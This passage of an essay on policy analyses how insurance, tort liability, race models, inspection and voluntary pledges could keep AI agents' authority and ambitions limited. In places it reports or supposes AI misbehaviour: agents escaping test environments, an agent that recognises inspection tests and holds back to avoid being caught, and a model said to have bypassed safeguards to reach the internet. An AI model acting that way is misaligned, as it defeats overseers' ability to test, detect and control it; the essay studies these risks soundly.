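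An insurance exclusion makes the deployer bear its own losses, which gives a wealthy firm a reason to limit its agents. It gives less reason to a firm that can escape those losses through bankruptcy. Like a flat premium, a blanket exclusion also fails to distinguish limited agents from ambitious ones. A firm whose agent only sorts mail loses the same cover as one whose agent trades with the firm's money.

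Insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but the cover is small compared with the largest possible losses. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. A law requiring that much cover today could stop those companies from operating, no matter how safe their agents were.

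Many firms also use the same models, so their losses may come at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $5 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer would pay about $50 million in most years. If a flaw in one shared model causes all the losses, it would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion in the other. The average is the same, but only an insurer with enormous reserves could survive the bad year.

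### Do limited agents cost less to insure?

Insurers have begun to ask about limits on authority. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that they are starting to distinguish AI that people supervise from fully autonomous systems. It recommends asking whether a named person is accountable for each system and what keeps agents out of data they don't need. Firms without good answers may pay more or lose cover. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* likewise expects premiums to depend increasingly on permissions and human approval. These are forecasts, and no insurer seems to have published what it would charge to cover the same agent with tight permissions and with loose ones.

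The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has gone furthest in linking insurance to limits on AI agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can often require particular precautions. The company's standard, AIUC-1, includes controls on the tools an agent may use and the size of its transactions. Testers check whether the agent can act outside its approved scope. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional.

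AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, proposes ways to measure an agent's exposure, including how many kinds of financial action it can start, the maximum value and speed of its transactions, and how long people would need to detect and reverse an error. An insurer that priced by these measures would charge more for broader authority. But a maximizer and a satisficer with the same permissions would score the same on them, even if the maximizer used its permissions a hundred times as often.

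AIUC lists changes to an agent's instructions, planning horizon or intended use among the events that should trigger a new assessment. This could catch a deployer who replaces a bounded task with an open-ended goal after buying a policy. The insurer would still need to estimate how much riskier the new goal was, and it has few past claims to judge from. For now, insurance is more likely to reward limits on authority, which an auditor can find in an agent's settings, than limits on goals. AIUC sells insurance to the firms it certifies, so it has a reason to pass them, though it loses money if their agents do damage.

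### Weil's case for punitive damages

Ordinary liability works worst for the largest disasters. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that if an AI system killed a million people, compensation would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance. Beyond that point, the developer has no financial reason to prevent even greater harm. He thinks the law should treat developing frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals, which already carry strict liability.

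In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident happens. Suppose that each year a system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion catastrophe that its developer could never pay for. The catastrophe adds $1 million a year to the expected harm. For the developer to expect to pay that much, a court would have to add $100 million in punitive damages to the $5 million whenever the smaller accident happened.

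The developer would need $105 million to pay this, so limited assets are again a problem. According to Harvard College (2026), where Weil spoke in February, he therefore combines punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

American law makes such an award difficult. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil's plan needs them even without such conduct. In 2003, the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are 20 times the compensation. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* asks AI safety researchers to lay the groundwork for such estimates.

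Developers might also respond by preventing only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. If agents kept escaping from their test environments, a developer could give them less authority, which might reduce the risk of both accidents and catastrophe. It could instead patch the particular flaw that had let them out and leave the larger risk almost unchanged. Weil concedes this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how much preventing the accident would also help prevent the catastrophe. That gives developers the right incentive only if a court can tell whether a fix reduces the larger risk.

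Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. This is a strong reason to prefer liability where accidents give plenty of warning. But a court can award damages only after someone has suffered a loss and sued. According to Claims Journal, the summer's attacks by AI agents caused no reported damage, so developers might have paid very little for them under Weil's plan, even though the attacks were clear warnings.

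## Can limits survive deployers who break them?

A deployer that expects to pay little for harm has a reason to drop its agents' limits, especially while its rivals keep theirs. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, two rivals each netted 40 per round when both capped their effort and 25 when neither did. A rival that broke the cap while the other kept it netted about 46.8. The cap therefore needs something to make the extra 6.8 not worth taking.

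### When it pays to keep a joint cap

Suppose the rivals meet in round after round, and a single breach ends the cap for good. A breaker gains 6.8 in each round until the other side notices, then loses 15 in every later round. If d is the value a firm places on the next round relative to the present one, and a breach takes k rounds to notice, keeping the cap pays when

dᵏ ≥ (46.8 − 40)/(46.8 − 25) ≈ 0.31.

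The minimum d is 31 percent if the other side notices after one round, and about 79 percent if it takes five.

Many firms are patient enough to keep a yearly cap. A firm that values a gain next year at 90 percent of the same gain this year would keep it even if a breach took eleven years to discover. A firm is more likely to break the cap when it doesn't expect a comparable next round, because it is almost bankrupt or because whoever wins this round will keep the market.

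The threat to end the cap after a breach also has to be believable. Both sides would still do better at 40 than at 25, so the victim has a reason to forgive, and a rival who expects forgiveness has less reason to comply.

A fine can deter a breach even by a firm that cares only about the present round, if the fine times the chance of detection exceeds 6.8. With a 50 percent chance of detection, a fine of 14 is enough. With a 10 percent chance, the fine has to be more than 68. That is more than either side earns in a round, so a firm with small reserves might be unable to pay it.

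### More rivals and slower news

Economists and AI researchers have modeled similar problems, in which AI developers can get ahead by neglecting safety. These models don't cover the goals a deployer gives its agents, but a deployer faces much the same choice when a limit protects everyone and puts only the firm that keeps it at a disadvantage.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

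If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent. A team that cuts safety bears the extra risk only if it would have won anyway, and with five teams it expects that to happen only one time in five.

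More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. The model's formula gives a risk of 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, when μ is 5 and e is 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent when each team knows both its own capability and its rival's, because close rivals cut safety to stay ahead. The size of this effect depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race. Still, it is a reason for inspectors to publish whether a firm kept its limits but not how good its agents are.

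A newer model gives a similar result about the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms split the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would also hurt a firm that had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

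But Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had found the opposite effect in a model where players compete by pushing an unsafe activity toward an unknown threshold that would destroy them all. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. If markets for agents work this way, whether one deployer is willing to remove every limit matters more than the number of deployers.

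Some forms of competition favor caution. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) showed that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition among the firms that buy access to a model generally raises the provider's investment in safety. Those firms bear some of the costs of unsafe models, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. This incentive applies only to harm that the buyers pay for.

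One firm's restraint can also lead its rivals to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect this if the firm can make a credible commitment. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. In Gan's main example, three developers each put half of their computing power into making models more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one of them cuts this research to the level that would be best for all three together, the others cut theirs only to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If all three make the same cut, the risk falls to 6 percent, so the lone developer achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the risks themselves.

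The speed of detection matters in these races too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms deciding when to stop developing a dangerous technology, where the danger ends only once both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the risk grows too large. When detection is slow, neither wants to stop first, and racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. With fast enough detection, both firms always stop eventually, and they stop too late only by about the time detection takes.

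Detection doesn't help much without trust. In a special case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival will never stop, whatever the rival sees. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster, even though both would have preferred to stop together.

### What an inspector can see

A breach is hard to detect when the limit is on an agent's goal. If $385 is the only fare on sale, an agent whose goal is a flight under $400 and one whose goal is the cheapest flight report the same result. They behave differently only if there is a cheaper fare that takes more searching to find, so months of identical records may be little help in telling which agent a firm is running.

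A deployer can also break a limit on the goal without removing it, by setting a threshold so demanding that the agent has to search like a maximizer. To detect this, an inspector would have to judge whether a fare threshold, for example, was reasonable for the route and week.

An inspector could instead plant opportunities, such as a cheaper fare on an obscure website, and see whether the agent searches for them. Suppose a maximizer recognizes four tests in five and stops early in those to avoid being caught. Ten independent tests would still expose it 89 percent of the time. But the tests probably wouldn't be independent, because an agent that recognizes one may recognize others like it. Agents in the vending-machine simulation often suspected they were in a test. The deployer could also change the instructions after the inspector left.

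Limits on authority and effort are much easier to check. Settings show what an agent may open or change, and logs show what it did. A bank can refuse payments above a set amount, and a cloud company's bill shows how much computing power the agent used. Some of these controls prevent a breach, so nobody has to detect it.

Certificates could help firms show these limits to others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an independent body certify how much user involvement an agent is designed for. Other developers and agents could check the certificate before dealing with that agent. The essay separates autonomy from what an agent's tools let it do, since an agent that can use only a calculator might run all day without supervision. A useful certificate would have to describe both, and even then it would not show whether the agent was trying to earn $50,000 or as much as possible.

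If banks, marketplaces and large buyers refused to deal with uncertified agents, a deployer would lose business by removing the certified limits, even if no regulator inspected it. This could work well for an agent that sells things or signs contracts, but not for one that breaks into a network.

Another approach is to cap the result. Fisheries regulators set quotas and weigh the catch, so they don't need to know how much a captain intended to catch. Regulators of futures markets similarly limit the size of a trader's position. Even an agent that maximizes would have to stop at such a cap. But a cap works only if someone can measure the result, and fishing crews have often responded to quotas by throwing back small fish to make room for more valuable ones.

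### When the deployer has its own copy

Open-weight models weaken the limits that developers build into their products, because anyone can download such a model, run it privately and retrain it. Once someone has a copy, the developer can't monitor how they use it or cut them off for breaking the rules, as the developer of a closed model can. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones.

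A limit that exists only in closed models may therefore hold back a determined deployer for about four months, until an open model of similar ability appears. To remove the limit, the deployer has to run and retrain a large open model, and keep working with an agent about four months behind the best. In a positional contest, that lag could be a bigger disadvantage than the limit. Switching to an open model makes most sense where the limit is a serious handicap and the quality of the model matters little, as in sending unwanted sales messages to millions of people.

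Most deployers write the model's goal themselves, so they can remove a limit on that goal without having a copy of the weights. Open weights matter more for limits that come from training, such as a refusal to lie to suppliers or a habit of asking before spending money.

Publishing research could, however, slow developers down. Gan shows that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. But Gan notes that in practice developers publish late and leave things out, and that their findings also reach foreign rivals. Current publishing practices therefore probably do little to slow the race between developers, while they make deployers harder to restrain.

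### Do current rules limit ambition?

Developers' published rules for their models come closest to limiting ambition itself. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to seek power in unauthorized ways. These rules restrict the ambitions a model might add to a task, but a customer can still ask for the highest lawful profit. The developer also writes the rules, trains the model to follow them and can revise them when it likes.

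Governments' work on agents mainly concerns what they are allowed to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on making agents secure, establishing whom they act for and controlling what they may access. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises firms to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they deploy it. A firm could follow all of this advice and still tell its agent to maximize profit. The advice is voluntary, though a customer could write it into a contract.

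The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties depend mostly on what a system is used for. Systems for uses such as hiring or credit decisions count as high-risk and need record-keeping and human oversight. A firm that turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of its provider. Changing an agent's goal from "find 50 customers" to "find as many customers as you can" doesn't trigger this transfer, because the system's use stays the same.

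The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of these duties. A large company with a 10 percent chance of being caught would expect to lose at most 0.3 percent of its turnover, so it would still profit from a breach that earned it more than that. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

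Illinois has taken another route with a law on audits of frontier AI, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits can raise the chance of detection, which in the contest has the same effect as raising the fine by the same proportion. But auditors need a standard, and if no rule specifies when a deployer's agent should stop, an agent that never stops can pass the audit.

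Lawmakers may have good reasons not to regulate an agent's ambition. A rule that made a sales agent stop after 50 customers would usually protect nobody, and a regulator would have to pick the number. Limits on access and spending reduce the damage an ambitious agent can do without requiring anyone to decide how much success is enough.

### How well have voluntary pledges held?

Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. It also warned that companies risk losing customers to less cautious competitors if they delay a model for more testing.

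Anthropic gave an example of the problem in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The old promise had also applied when rivals were close, which is when a pause would hurt the company most because it may lose its place. A company with a large lead can stop for a while and still be ahead.

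Developers' public position then moved toward restraint. A letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and on September 12 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Such endorsements require little sacrifice until one laboratory has to slow down before the others.

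OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, after one of them bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company said the pause hurt it competitively. This shows that a developer will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage without a legal order, at least after an embarrassing failure.

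On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists these as internal controls on models, a team to make sure the controls work, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review the audits and have problems fixed.

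The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or gaining access in unintended ways. They address agents that exceed their authority, but not customers who give agents open-ended goals. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding." Gan adds that the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop models or require them to publish the audits. Outsiders may therefore never learn of a breach.

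The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced after a meeting on December 3 that they would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done anything, but a company can meet them all with weak standards.

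Other laws could make the promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertised its audits and then skipped them, the agency might have a case against it, even though the accord itself creates no penalty.

Anthropic went further on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay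 if its security wasn't good enough by January.

The company's shares rose 16 percent that day, according to a longer Chinese edition of the article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. But a broker recommended the shares on the same day and the company joined a major stock index, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Customers may hardly notice a six-week delay.

OpenAI responded within hours with a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, raising the limit as safety methods improve. This would cap capability rather than ambition, so it could rule out a brilliant agent whose task ends while allowing a mediocre one whose goal is to make as much money as possible. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate this measure differently, which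 makes their results hard to compare. Rivals therefore couldn't easily tell whether anyone had exceeded a joint limit based on it.

A private agreement to slow down also carries a legal risk, because competition authorities could treat it as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, does not think the industry needs to slow down, and a slowdown would reduce his company's chip sales.

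Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply. OpenAI also wants common standards, so that careful companies don't lose to careless ones, but it hasn't proposed penalties or described the government's role. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, while Amodei wants the law to start with a wait of about 60 to 90 days. This suggests that a company may be willing to accept a much longer wait if its rivals have to do the same.
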